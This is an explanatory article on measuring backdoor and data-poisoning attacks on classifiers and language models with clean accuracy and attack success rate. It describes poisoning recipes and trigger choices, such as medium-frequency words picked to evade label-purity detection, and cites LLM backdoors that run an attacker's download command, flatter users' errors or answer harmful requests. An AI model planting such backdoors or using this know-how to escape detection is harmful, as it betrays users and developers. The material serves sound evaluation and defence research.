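# Measuring backdoor attacks with clean accuracy and attack success rate when the trigger is an ordinary feature

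## What a backdoor attack is and what the two standard metrics are for

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model before it reaches its users, so that the model gives an output the attacker chose whenever a particular feature, called the trigger, appears in the input, and behaves normally otherwise. The chosen output is called the target output, or the target label when the model sorts inputs into classes. Researchers usually describe the result with two percentages. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model answers correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target output. Both metrics date back to 2017 attacks on image recognition, where the triggers were bright pixels, stickers and pairs of glasses. They are easy to interpret when ordinary inputs never contain the trigger.

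### One classifier and the string "cf"

A model that labels film reviews as positive or negative is a classifier, meaning that it assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. To build it, the developer collects training data, here thousands of reviews with their correct labels. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's labels mostly match the correct ones. Finally, the developer checks the model on a test set of reviews that were not used in training.

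Data poisoning means tampering with the training data. Suppose an attacker takes 100 negative reviews from the 10,000 in the training set, inserts the meaningless string "cf" somewhere in each, and changes their labels to positive. The complaints in those reviews still appear with a negative label in thousands of other examples, but "cf" always appears with a positive label, so training associates "cf" with the positive label. The trained model still classifies an ordinary bad review as negative, but classifies the same review as positive if "cf" is added. Here "cf" is the trigger and "positive" is the target label. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added, is 1%.

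The string "cf" comes from *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020). They planted the backdoor differently. Their attacker alters the weights of a published model, which the victim downloads and trains further on clean data. The resulting model looks the same from the outside. In one of their examples, a one-line negative review of a "lifeless movie", inserting "cf" raised the model's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%.

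The attacker doesn't have to change the labels. In an altered-label attack, which many papers call "dirty-label", the attacker adds the trigger to examples from other classes and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) formally define both in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* and point out that they have the same aim at test time, which is for an input from another class to get the target label once it carries the trigger. CA and ASR therefore apply to both unchanged. Clean-label attacks typically require more poisoned examples, according to a survey of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute.

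### Three aims of poisoning and what measures each

A backdoor is one of several attacks that use poisoned data. NIST sorts poisoning attacks by what they damage, and each type needs its own measurement.

Some attackers want to make a model perform worse overall. The earliest poisoning attacks in computer security were of this kind. One fed a spam filter "spam" full of words from legitimate mail until the filter started to block real messages. Accuracy on clean test data, or a similar metric such as precision or recall, measures this damage. NIST notes that the developer can usually detect it by watching these standard metrics.

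Other attackers want a wrong answer on one or a few chosen test inputs and do not care about the rest. For example, a loan applicant might want one particular application approved. Accuracy is a poor measure of this attack because one changed answer in a test set of 10,000 inputs moves it by only 0.01 percentage points, and the chosen input may not be in the test set at all. A better measure is whether the chosen input gets the wrong answer, or how often it does over repeated training runs.

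A backdoor attacker wants to control the model's output on every input that carries the trigger, including inputs nobody has written yet. One example can't show this, so the attack success rate (ASR) is measured over many triggered inputs. The attacker also wants the model to behave as before on all other inputs, so the evaluation needs clean accuracy (CA) too.

The line between backdoor attacks and attacks on a single input is blurry. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on face-recognition models that use two kinds of "key". The first was a pattern, such as a pair of glasses, meant to make the model identify any wearer as a chosen person. This took around 50 poisoned images in a training set of about 600,000. The second was a single photograph, and the backdoor had to work only on noisy copies of it.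 Five poisoned images were enough. The paper calls both attacks backdoors and reports a success rate for each, though the second is close to a targeted attack on one input.

### The two formulas

Write $f$ for the model, $D$ for a set of clean test inputs $x$ with their true labels $y$, $y_t$ for the target label, and $T(x)$ for the input $x$ after someone has inserted the trigger. Then

$$\text{CA} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D : f(x)=y\}}{\#D}$$

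$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq y_t \text{ and } f(T(x))=y_t\}}{\#\{(x,y)\in D : y\neq y_t\}}$$

Clean accuracy (CA) is the fraction of untouched inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is measured on test inputs whose true label is not the target. It is the fraction of these inputs that the model assigns the target label after the trigger is inserted into each one.

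If a test set has 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, a model that labels 900 of them correctly has a CA of 90%. If the model labels 490 of the 500 negative reviews positive after "cf" is inserted, the ASR is 98%. The ASR excludes the 500 positive reviews because the model should label them positive with or without the trigger, and including them would count correct labels as attack successes. Kurita and colleagues call this restricted form the "label flip rate", as does *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), which gives the general formula for any target label. Not every paper restricts the count this way.

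Models that write text rather than pick a label need looser versions of the two metrics. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) replaces the test of whether the label equals $y_t$ with a success function that scores each output between 0 and 1, for instance by how insulting it is, and averages that score over the triggered inputs. It replaces clean accuracy with any suitable performance measure, averaged over the clean inputs.

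### Why each number needs the other

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of backdoors in image classifiers, shows clearly why there are two metrics. In its threat model, a victim outsources training to a stranger and tests the returned model on held-out data that the stranger has never seen. The victim rejects the model if its accuracy falls below a required level. The attacker therefore needs the model to pass that test and to give different answers from an honestly trained model when the trigger is present. Clean accuracy (CA) measures the first condition and attack success rate (ASR) measures the second.

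A model's owner can compute clean accuracy (CA) at any time, but computing attack success rate (ASR) requires knowing the trigger, so only the attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, can measure it. A high ASR shows that the trigger works, and an unchanged CA shows that the owner would see nothing odd in a routine test. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) notes that an attack that raises ASR but wrecks CA is not useful, because the owner would notice.

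To judge whether accuracy is "unchanged", researchers usually compare it with that of a reference model, trained in the same way on the same data without the poison. Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, ran almost exactly the experiment sketched above, with 10,000 film reviews for training and a harmless-looking sentence about a trip to the cinema in place of "cf". Their reference model had an accuracy of 84.50%. With 100 poisoned reviews, a rate of 1%, and a 15-word trigger sentence, accuracy was 84.37% and ASR was 95.47%. That drop of 0.13 percentage points in accuracy is too small to arouse suspicion. Halving the poison to 50 reviews cut ASR to 78.44% but left accuracy at 83.95%, so the backdoor became much weaker while the accuracy the owner sees barely changed.

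Two extreme models make it plain that neither number is enough alone. The first ignores its input and always answers "positive". Its ASR is a perfect 100%, since every negative review with "cf" in it comes out positive, as does every negative review without it. There is no backdoor in this model, only a broken classifier, and its CA of 50% on a balanced test exposes it. (On an unbalanced test the exposure is weaker. If 90% of the test mail is legitimate, a spam filter that always answers "not spam" has an accuracy of 90%.)

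The other extreme is an unpoisoned model, where CA is at its highest and there is also no backdoor. Kurita and colleagues measured one such model on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences, and found an accuracy of 92.9% and a label flip rate of 4.2%. The 4.2% is the share of negative sentences containing a trigger string that the model labels positive even though nobody has attacked it.

Real experiments produce results close to both extremes. The table gives Kurita and colleagues' results for spam detection on the Enron e-mail collection, where the attacker wants spam to pass as legitimate and knows the victim's training data. Clean performance is measured by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that averages over the two classes, so poor performance on either class lowers it. BadNet, which follows Gu's paper, is plain training on poisoned data. RIPPLe and RIPPLES are Kurita and colleagues'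 own methods, designed to protect clean performance.

| Model | ASR (label flip rate, %) | Clean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 0.4 | 99.0 |
| BadNet | 97.1 | 41.0 |
| RIPPLe | 0.4 | 98.8 |
| RIPPLES | 57.8 | 98.8 |

BadNet's scores are close to those of a model that always gives the target answer. It would be the best attack in the table on ASR alone, but an owner would quickly discard the filter. RIPPLe has an excellent clean score because its backdoor failed, leaving its ASR equal to that of the unpoisoned model. Only RIPPLES has both a working trigger and an intact filter, and its trigger works a little more than half the time. Kurita and colleagues kept clean examples of the non-target class in the poisoned data to avoid a model that predicts only the target.

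### From stop signs to language models

Both metrics were in use before they had their current names. Gu and colleagues did not write "attack success rate", but they reported clean and backdoored results side by side throughout. In their handwritten-digit experiment, the backdoored network was meant to read each marked digit as the next one up. Its error rate on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without a backdoor, and it failed to give the attacker's answer on only 0.56% of marked images. When the trigger was a yellow square on stop signs, the backdoored network's average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without a backdoor, and it classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

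A few months later, Chen and colleagues gave the metrics their lasting names and definitions. They noted that most earlier poisoning work had tried to make a model worse, whereas a backdoor should preserve its overall performance. They defined attack success rate and "standard test accuracy", and required the latter to be similar to that of a model trained on untouched data. They also defined a third metric, the success rate with a wrong key, which should be 0%. If the key is a particular pair of glasses, for example, someone wearing a different pair should not get in. This third metric was less widely adopted. Dai and Chen kept success rate and test accuracy when they applied the attack to text, but left out the wrong-key rate. Fendley and colleagues' general list of metrics, drawn from 65 papers on language-model poisoning, includes nothing equivalent.

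Current work on large language models still reports ASR and clean accuracy, calculated as they were in 2017, although the target is now a behaviour rather than a label. Zeng and colleagues used both metrics to test defences on models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Without a defence, their backdoors in the Llama model had ASRs between 74.3% and 100%. Khilar trained small models to correct users who suggest a wrong answer to a factual question, but to agree with them when the prompt opens with a nonsense phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". Here ASR is the share of triggered prompts on which the model agrees with the error, near 100% for a working backdoor, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts that it answers correctly, about 88%.

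Researchers have also mostly kept to triggers that rarely appear in clean data. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put their bright pixels is always dark in clean digits. Kurita and colleagues used rare strings because a common keyword such as "the" would probably activate the backdoor on unrelated texts and make the attack easy to detect. They also tried the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and got a label flip rate of 100% with clean accuracy at 92%. But film reviews presumably seldom mention Nvidia, so that 92% is weak evidence of how the same backdoor would behave on business news, where the name is common.

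## Building the test sets and computing the two numbers

Clean accuracy (CA) needs a set of clean inputs, and attack success rate (ASR) needs a second set with the trigger added. Two teams can report very different ASRs for the same model if they make different choices about how to build the second set and score the outputs.

### Which inputs get the trigger

For a classifier, the trigger normally goes into every test input whose true label is not the target, but inserting it can be more complicated than adding "cf". *BITE* (Gupta, Yan and Ren, 2022) describes an attack whose trigger is a list of everyday words, beginning with "just", "really" and "and". At test time, a program goes down the list and adds each word that fits the sentence. In their example, "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film", and the program skips "and" and "even" because they don't fit.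 Some test sentences therefore contain more trigger words than others, and the ASR averages over all of them.

Adding a trigger can also change what a text means. In *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) point out that a label may flip because the edited text now says something else, and that ignoring this possibility overstates the attack. They scored the similarity in meaning between original and triggered texts, with higher scores for closer meanings. On film-review sentences, inserting fixed words scored 92.97, adding a fixed sentence scored 83.78, and rewriting the sentence in an unusual grammatical form scored 66.49. The same rewriting scored only 40.22 on a set of toxic posts, where some of the "wrong" labels may be correct for the new text. Fendley and colleagues note that inserting even the single word "no" can completely change a reader's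 understanding. This matters for an ordinary trigger, meaning one that also occurs in clean data, because common words, unlike "cf", usually carry meaning.

When the target output is a behaviour, the test prompts themselves must not invite it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested models that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The target output was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". For the rare string, they wrote 1,000 harmless terminal tasks and threw out requests to download or install something, since these could prompt a similar command without any trigger. For the file paths, they wrote 995 setup requests using 982 paths, none of which appeared in the poisoned training documents. ASR at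 one stage of training was 92.0% on these new paths and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents. The model had evidently learned the general pattern, which testing only the old paths couldn't have shown.

### Where the trigger goes

An evaluator also has to choose where to put the trigger. In their main test, Hu and colleagues put their rare string in a short block of context after the task, such as a chat message or a log excerpt, where an attacker might plant it. In another test, they put it between two words of the task, at a random point. The largest model's ASR was 10.5% in the first test and 12.5% in the second, so position made little difference here. Other triggers may be more sensitive to position, and an evaluator who tries several positions and reports only the best one will overstate the attack. It is safer to fix the position in advance, or to draw it at random for each input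 and say so.

A file path can't go at a random point in a sentence, so someone has to write a request around it. This makes it hard to compare the two triggers. After all training, the largest model had an ASR of 92.7% with the file paths and 10.5% with the rare string, but the underlying requests were different too. One of the file-path requests asks for help setting up servers with a "remote setup script", which is close in kind to the target output. The screening had removed such requests from the rare-string test. Unpoisoned models never gave the attacker's command on either set, so the gap isn't a matter of ordinary mistakes. A poisoned model might still be readier to give the command when the request already calls for a script, and part of the gap may come from that. Testing both triggers on the same requests would settle it. (Inputs that contain the trigger naturally avoid the insertion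 problem altogether, but they need a test of their own.)

### The denominator

Suppose a test set has 1,000 reviews, 500 of them positive, and "positive" is the target label. The evaluator adds the trigger to all 1,000. The model still correctly labels the 500 positive reviews as positive, but it now also labels 350 of the 500 negative reviews as positive. For these same outputs, ASR is 350/500, or 70%, if the evaluator counts only the negative reviews, and (500 + 350)/1,000, or 85%, if the evaluator counts all the reviews.

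More generally, let $q$ be the share of test inputs that already have the target label and keep it, and let $a$ be the ASR on the rest. Including everything gives

$$A = q + (1-q)\,a.$$

The inflation is largest when the attack is weak and the target class is common. A trigger with no effect ($a=0$) scores 50% on a balanced two-class test and 90% on a mail test where 90% of the messages are legitimate and "legitimate" is the target. With ten equally common classes, the inflation is small, raising a rate of 70% to 73%. A reader who knows $q$ can recover the stricter figure as $a = (A-q)/(1-q)$.

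Gupta and colleagues exclude inputs that already have the target label. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) does the same, and computes a separate ASR for each class by dividing the number of inputs misclassified as that class by the number that don't belong to it. Separate figures are useful because a backdoor can work better towards one class than another. In one of the paper's models, a version of the language model BERT trained on film reviews, ASR was 100% towards "positive" and 93.0% towards "negative".

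The general formula in Fendley and colleagues' review does not include this exclusion. For an attack with a target label, it gives the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model assigns that label, whatever their true label, and the attacker chooses which inputs to trigger. If the attacker chose all 1,000 reviews, the result would be 85%. A paper that uses the formula still has to report which inputs it included.

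Other experiments count only inputs from a single source class. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign result, for example, covers only marked stop signs. With two classes, the source class contains every non-target input, but with more classes the two ways of counting can give very different results. If a test has four classes of 100 inputs each, and the trigger flips 95 inputs from one non-target class and 50 from each of the other two, ASR is 95% for the first class alone and 195/300, or 65%, for all non-target inputs. Both figures are correct, but they apply to attackers with different aims.

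Even with the right denominator, some of the 350 flipped reviews may be ordinary mistakes that an unpoisoned model would also make. The reference ASR is the rate at which an unpoisoned model makes these mistakes, so measuring it requires a second model.

Class balance also affects the clean metric. Zhang and colleagues use accuracy for most datasets but macro-F1 for offensive posts and spam, where one label is much more common than the other. F1 for a class is high only if the model finds most of its members and is usually right when it assigns that label. The spam filter that passes everything has 90% accuracy on mostly legitimate mail, but its F1 is about 95 for legitimate mail and 0 for spam, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is only about 47.

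### What counts as the target output

Some text outputs, such as a fixed string or an obvious change of form, are nearly as easy to check as a classifier's label. In one experiment in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), the model is meant to switch from English to German after the trigger, which language-identification software can detect.

Hu and colleagues searched each output for a command that fetches the attacker's address and runs the result. They accepted small variations in the command but did not count the address alone. A matching command might still fail, so they used a second language model to check a sample of the matches. It classified 98.5% of the file-path matches and 93.7% of the rare-string matches as commands that would run as written.

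Searching for a fixed string can't detect harmfulness or sentiment, so researchers usually give each output to a judge model. This is a language model or classifier that either decides whether the output counts as a successful attack or scores it on a scale. An average of graded scores is ambiguous because 50% could mean that half the outputs are fully insulting or that all of them are mildly so.

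Tests of harmful behaviour should report the attack success rate (ASR) both with and without the trigger. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studies small models that learn from a backdoored teacher to answer harmful requests when a trigger is present and to refuse them otherwise. It reports the share of harmful requests that the model answers with the trigger ("Trigger ASR") and without it ("Clean ASR"), averaged over five sets of requests. With 3% of the training data poisoned, one model had a Trigger ASR of about 67% and a Clean ASR below 5%. Without the Clean ASR, readers could not tell whether the model answers most harmful requests even when the trigger is absent. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on language models, also labels its ASR as measured with the trigger. Clean ASR is different from clean accuracy. It is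 also different from the reference ASR, because it is measured on the poisoned model.

Judges make mistakes, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these affect the result. Their subject is jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, but the arithmetic is the same for backdoors. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

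$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These rates would result if the judge counted 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes on the first system, and 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the second. If the backdoor never worked, the measured rates would still be 30% and 16%.

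Comparing outputs with and without the trigger removes some of this error, provided the judge is equally reliable on both. The false positives then cancel, but the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. That factor is 0.6 for both systems here, so a true gap of 50 points would be measured as 30. The judge may also be less reliable on triggered outputs. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that nonsense text in a jailbreak can produce confused answers that judges mistake for successes, and a nonsense trigger might do the same.

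The choice of prompts can reintroduce the denominator problem. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found that it included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of the relevant policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model should answer the acceptable ones with or without a trigger, so counting those answers as attack successes is the same mistake as counting positive reviews that stay positive.

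### What replaces clean accuracy

A model that writes text has no single accuracy, so researchers use tests of general ability instead. *Double Backdoored* (2024), which studies models that write code, uses the share of programming tasks that the model solves in one attempt. Fendley and colleagues list other measures, including perplexity (how well the model predicts text) and shifts in ideological bias, and recommend allowing several at once.

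Hu and colleagues tested their models on five standard benchmarks of reading and common sense. Their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. On 300 requests for terminal commands, the poisoned models gave exactly the right command 11.5% of the time and the unpoisoned model 11.9%. These results are good evidence that the poison did no broad damage, but they can't rule out smaller losses, because a benchmark can only detect the loss of an ability the model already had. Models of this size scored close to chance on WinoGrande, one of the five benchmarks, and an exact-match score of about 12% can't fall much further.

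### One sample or thirty-two

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can activate the backdoor on one attempt and not on the next. Pass@1 is the share of individual outputs that contain the target output. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 outputs contains it. If each output has a 5% chance of success and the outputs are independent, then Pass@1 is 5% and Pass@32 is

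$$1-(1-0.05)^{32}\approx 81\%.$$

Both figures are correct, and they describe the same model. Hu and colleagues report both but lead with Pass@32, because a deployed model receives the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Pass@32 is a reasonable measure of the attacker's prospects, while Pass@1 measures how often one user's request will set off the backdoor.

One figure can't be converted into the other without knowing how the successes are spread over the prompts. The table gives the two extremes.

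| Pass@1 | Pass@32 if every prompt has the same chance | Pass@32 if each prompt always or never succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1.9% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 27.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 80.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 99.9% | 20% |

A Pass@32 of 92.7% is compatible with any Pass@1 from about 8% to 92.7%. The first row matters for controls. When Hu and colleagues removed the trigger from the rare-string tasks, they found the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of outputs. That is a per-output rate, and the matching Pass@32 could be as high as 1.9%. Comparing that with the triggered Pass@32 of 10.5% still supports their conclusion, but the gap is smaller than the one between 0.06% and 10.5%.

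Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate was based on 392 outputs per prompt and the second on one. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success. They also took 49 samples per prompt from two Llama 2 models at various temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose as temperature increased. An evaluation should therefore state both the temperature and the number of samples.

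### When the attack has a single target

An average can also hide large differences between inputs. This is clearest for poisoning aimed at one chosen test input, where researchers typically attack a random selection of targets and report the average success rate. Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026) that this average mixes easy and hard targets.

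The experiment used 100 pictures of planes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Each attack tried to make a model assign one picture to one of the nine other classes, which gave 900 attacks. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training data and was repeated over eight separate training runs. The average success rate was 78.94%, but few attacks were close to it. Of the 900 attacks, 58.67% succeeded in all eight runs, and 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of them.

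To predict which pictures are hard to attack, they trained 100 unpoisoned models and recorded how often the models classified each picture correctly during training. They then attacked the 50 most and 50 least reliably classified pictures in each of the ten classes, which took 72,000 runs. For planes, the attack success rate was 47.28% on the reliably classified pictures and 93.83% on the unreliable ones. They recommend reporting results on the hardest targets, because an average makes an attack that works only on easy targets look more threatening than it is.

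The attack may not account for all of that gap. Even without poisoning, a model often mislabels an unreliable picture, sometimes with the label the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of picture and target class from a later analysis for this reason, but the 72,000 runs include them. Across 200 randomly chosen pictures, the prediction's correlation with success was only −0.14 for the main attack, though −0.51 for another, and it was inconsistent on a dataset with 200 classes.

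Xu and colleagues leave out backdoor attacks, where they think difficulty depends mostly on the trigger. But the average ASR is still ambiguous for backdoors. A backdoor with an average ASR of 70% might flip the same 70% of reviews in every training run, or flip all of them in 70% of runs and none in the rest.

### Sampling error and training seeds

An ASR from a finite test set is an estimate. If the test inputs are independent draws from the inputs of interest, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and an approximate 95% interval for a measured rate $p$ on $n$ inputs is

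$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This gives 70% ± 4 points for 350 successes out of 500, and 70% ± 13 points for 35 out of 50. *BackdoorLLM* reports that ASR rose from 82.71% to 87.88% as the number of poisoned examples grew from 100 to 400. On a test of 200 prompts, each figure would have a margin of about 5 points, and the rise would be weak evidence of a trend. Here $n$ is the number of inputs. Drawing 32 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts does not give 32,000 independent trials, because outputs from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

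The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%. With no successes in 300 trials, it gives 0% ± 0, even though the true rate could be above zero. A better upper bound is the rate that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Solving $(1-p)^{300}=0.05$ gives $p\approx 1\%$, or roughly $3/n$ for $n$ trials. So a backdoor that doesn't fire on any of 300 clean prompts could still fire on up to about 1% of such prompts, which would be a lot of activations in a widely used product. Similarly, an ASR of 100% on 300 inputs only supports a claim that the true rate is about 99% or more.

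These intervals don't account for variation between training runs. A number called the seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data, and a different seed can produce a much stronger or weaker backdoor from the same poison. Hu and colleagues trained each poisoned model in their main experiments with three seeds. For the middle-sized model and the file-path trigger, the average Pass@32 was 51.9%, but individual runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The binomial margin on 995 prompts is only about 3 points, so someone who trained one model and reported that margin could have been about 30 points away from the three-run average. Three runs are also too few to estimate the average precisely, since a standard 95% interval based on these values would cover the whole range from 0% to 100%. Listing the result of every run is more informative.

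Single runs can also distort a trend. To save computation, Hu and colleagues used one seed to test lower poisoning rates with the rare string. ASR was 0.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, but 1.4% at one-twentieth of that rate. They attribute the reversal to noise, which is plausible because the difference is between about 8 and 14 successes out of 1,000 prompts. The curve starts at an ASR of 20.0% for a poisoning rate of 0.1%, which came from the strongest of three runs that averaged 10.5%. The fall therefore looks steeper than it would if the curve started from the average.

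Running several seeds helps only if the report uses them all, because reporting only the best run exaggerates the typical result. If five runs have ASRs of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%, the best is 100% but the average is 80%, and a victim who trains the model once could get any of the five. Zhang and colleagues trained with five seeds but give the best ASR for each label in their main results. Their reason was that the label each trigger produces changes from seed to seed in their attack. They show the individual results separately, and most are close to 100%.

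## Checking whether the trigger is rare and separable in the training data

A high ASR and unchanged clean accuracy indicate a working, hidden backdoor only if four assumptions about the trigger hold. Evaluators seldom mention these assumptions because a string like "cf" easily meets them, but an ordinary feature used as a trigger may violate any of them.

1. The trigger is almost absent from clean data. Otherwise the clean test set contains triggered inputs, ordinary users set off the backdoor by accident, and clean training examples contradict the poisoned ones.
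2. The trigger carries no information about the label. This allows an evaluator to credit a high ASR to the poison. The word "superb" pushes any decent review classifier towards "positive", whether or not anyone has attacked it.
3. Inserting the trigger leaves the true label unchanged. Otherwise some of the counted successes are correct answers, as when someone adds "not" to a review.
4. The model can tell the trigger apart from other features. Otherwise the backdoor also responds to things that resemble the trigger, and an ASR measured on the trigger alone doesn't show how widely it fires.

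Even a meaningless string can be hard to tell apart from other features. *BadNL* (Chen, Salem and colleagues, 2020) tested misspelled words as triggers. The software converted words outside its dictionary to a single "unknown" marker, which the model learned to connect with the target label. An ordinary typo produces the same marker, so it could set off the same backdoor. *BFClass* (Li, Mekala and colleagues, 2021) reports that in classifiers that split words into pieces, a harmless word that shares a piece with the trigger can also flip labels at a high rate.

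Attack papers are most explicit about rarity. Kurita and colleagues avoided common words partly because they expected a victim's later training on clean text to overwrite the backdoor, but they ran no test that varied the trigger's frequency. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) still lists low background frequency as a requirement, and checks it by counting words in three collections of chatbot conversations. Its example of a rare word, "petrichor", appears in about 8 of every 100,000 conversation rounds in one collection, 4 in another and none in the third.

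*Attack of the Tails* (2020) formally defines rarity for federated learning, in which many users train a shared model on their own private data. It calls a set of examples "edge-case" if every input in the set has a probability of at most some small $p$. This condition is weak for text because almost any long review is improbable as a whole, even if all its words are common. For a trigger word, it is more useful to measure the total share of clean inputs that contain it.

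Attackers also have reason to avoid very rare words, since people can spot them by reading the data or simply counting words. Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker does best with words of medium frequency, such as "director" or "comedy" in film reviews. These are ordinary triggers, so an evaluator has to take them seriously.

### Counting the labels that go with the trigger

The more common a trigger is in the clean data, the less a fixed number of poisoned examples changes how strongly it is associated with the target label. Suppose a training set has 10,000 clean film reviews, and an attacker adds 100 poisoned ones, each a negative review that contains the trigger and is labeled "positive". If the trigger never occurs in the clean reviews, 100% of the examples containing it have the target label. Now suppose the trigger is "film", which occurs in 4,000 of the clean reviews, half of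 them positive. Then 2,100 of the 4,100 examples containing it have the target label, or about 51%, compared with 50% before the attack.

In general, let $n$ be the number of clean examples that contain the trigger, $s$ the share of those that already have the target label, and $m$ the number of poisoned examples. The share of all trigger-containing examples with the target label is

$$r=\frac{sn+m}{n+m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=n\,\frac{r-s}{1-r}.$$

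With $s$ = 50%, reaching a share of 90% takes four poisoned examples for every clean one that contains the trigger. For "film", that means 16,000 poisoned reviews, more than the whole clean training set.

| Clean examples containing the trigger | Share with the target label after adding 100 poisoned examples | Poisoned examples needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 95% | 40 |
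| 100 | 75% | 400 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 4,000 |
| 4,000 | 51% | 16,000 |

Li and colleagues use nearly the same quantity to look for attacks. They define a word's "label purity" as the share of training examples containing the word that have the most common label among those examples. A developer can compute this for every word without knowing the trigger. When they plotted purity against frequency, rare triggers stood out. A trigger with a purity of 51% would not stand out, so the clean examples that contain the trigger make the attack harder to detect as well as weaker.

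### Why the count is only a guide

Real models need much less poison than the count suggests. Li and colleagues trained BERT on IMDb film reviews, with trigger words of various frequencies inserted at random positions. For each word they looked for the lowest poisoning rate that gave an ASR above 90%. This minimum rose almost in a straight line with the share of reviews containing the word, and they put a lower bound on it:

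$$\text{minimum poisoning rate} \geq 0.092\,\rho + 0.15.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of training reviews that contain the word, and both sides appear to be in percent, because only that reading fits the paper's other results. For a word in 10% of reviews, the bound is about 1.1%, or 108 poisoned reviews added to 10,000 clean ones. The table above implies 4,000. If the clean reviews containing the word are split evenly between the labels, adding 108 poisoned ones raises the share of reviews with the word that have the target label to only 55%.

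The result is more surprising among reviews with a negative tone. About 500 clean ones would contain "director" and be labeled "negative", compared with 108 poisoned ones labeled "positive". A model that used only the word and the review's tone should still predict "negative". BERT was probably also using something else, most likely how the word fits into its sentence, since poisoning inserts "director" at random rather than in a sentence about the director.

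Two results support this explanation. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Li and colleagues got an ASR of 99.56% when they inserted "director" at a fixed position, but only 22.85% when they inserted it at random positions. The word was equally common in both cases, but far fewer clean reviews have it at that fixed position, so fewer correctly labeled examples counteract the poisoned ones.

The other result comes from *BadNL*, where Chen and colleagues also inserted each trigger where it was least surprising under a language model. The ASR of common words was about 8 points lower than with a fixed position, while rare words still reached 99.6%. Changing the trigger's position therefore does little to reduce ASR by itself. The loss seems to come from making a common word appear as it does in clean text. An ASR measured with inserted words may not hold when the same words occur naturally, so natural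 use needs a separate test.

The count can also overstate the attack's strength. In a clean-label attack with a trigger that is otherwise absent, the share is 100%, but the trigger adds little because the rest of each text already predicts the label. Counting words one at a time also misses triggers made of words that are common separately but rare together. For these, an evaluator should count both the full combination and each of its parts.

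### Low ASRs and equal poisoning rates

In Li and colleagues' "director" results, random insertion at a 0.5% poisoning rate gives an ASR of 22.85%. Someone who tested only that setting might call the model resistant. At around 1%, the same attack passes 90% because the extra poison outweighs the clean examples that contradict it. A low ASR for a common word is therefore poor evidence of a robust model unless the evaluator has also tried more poison.

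Equal poisoning rates don't make two triggers comparable. By Li and colleagues' bound, a rate of 0.5% can give an ASR above 90% only for words that occur in fewer than about 4% of reviews. A comparison at that rate would rank a rare word far above a common one, even though both might work perfectly at 2%. It is fairer to compare the lowest poisoning rate at which each trigger reaches a chosen ASR. Chen and colleagues did this with a 90% threshold on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences rated on a five-point scale. Their fixed triggers needed a rate of 2%, and their less obvious ones needed between 3% and 6%.

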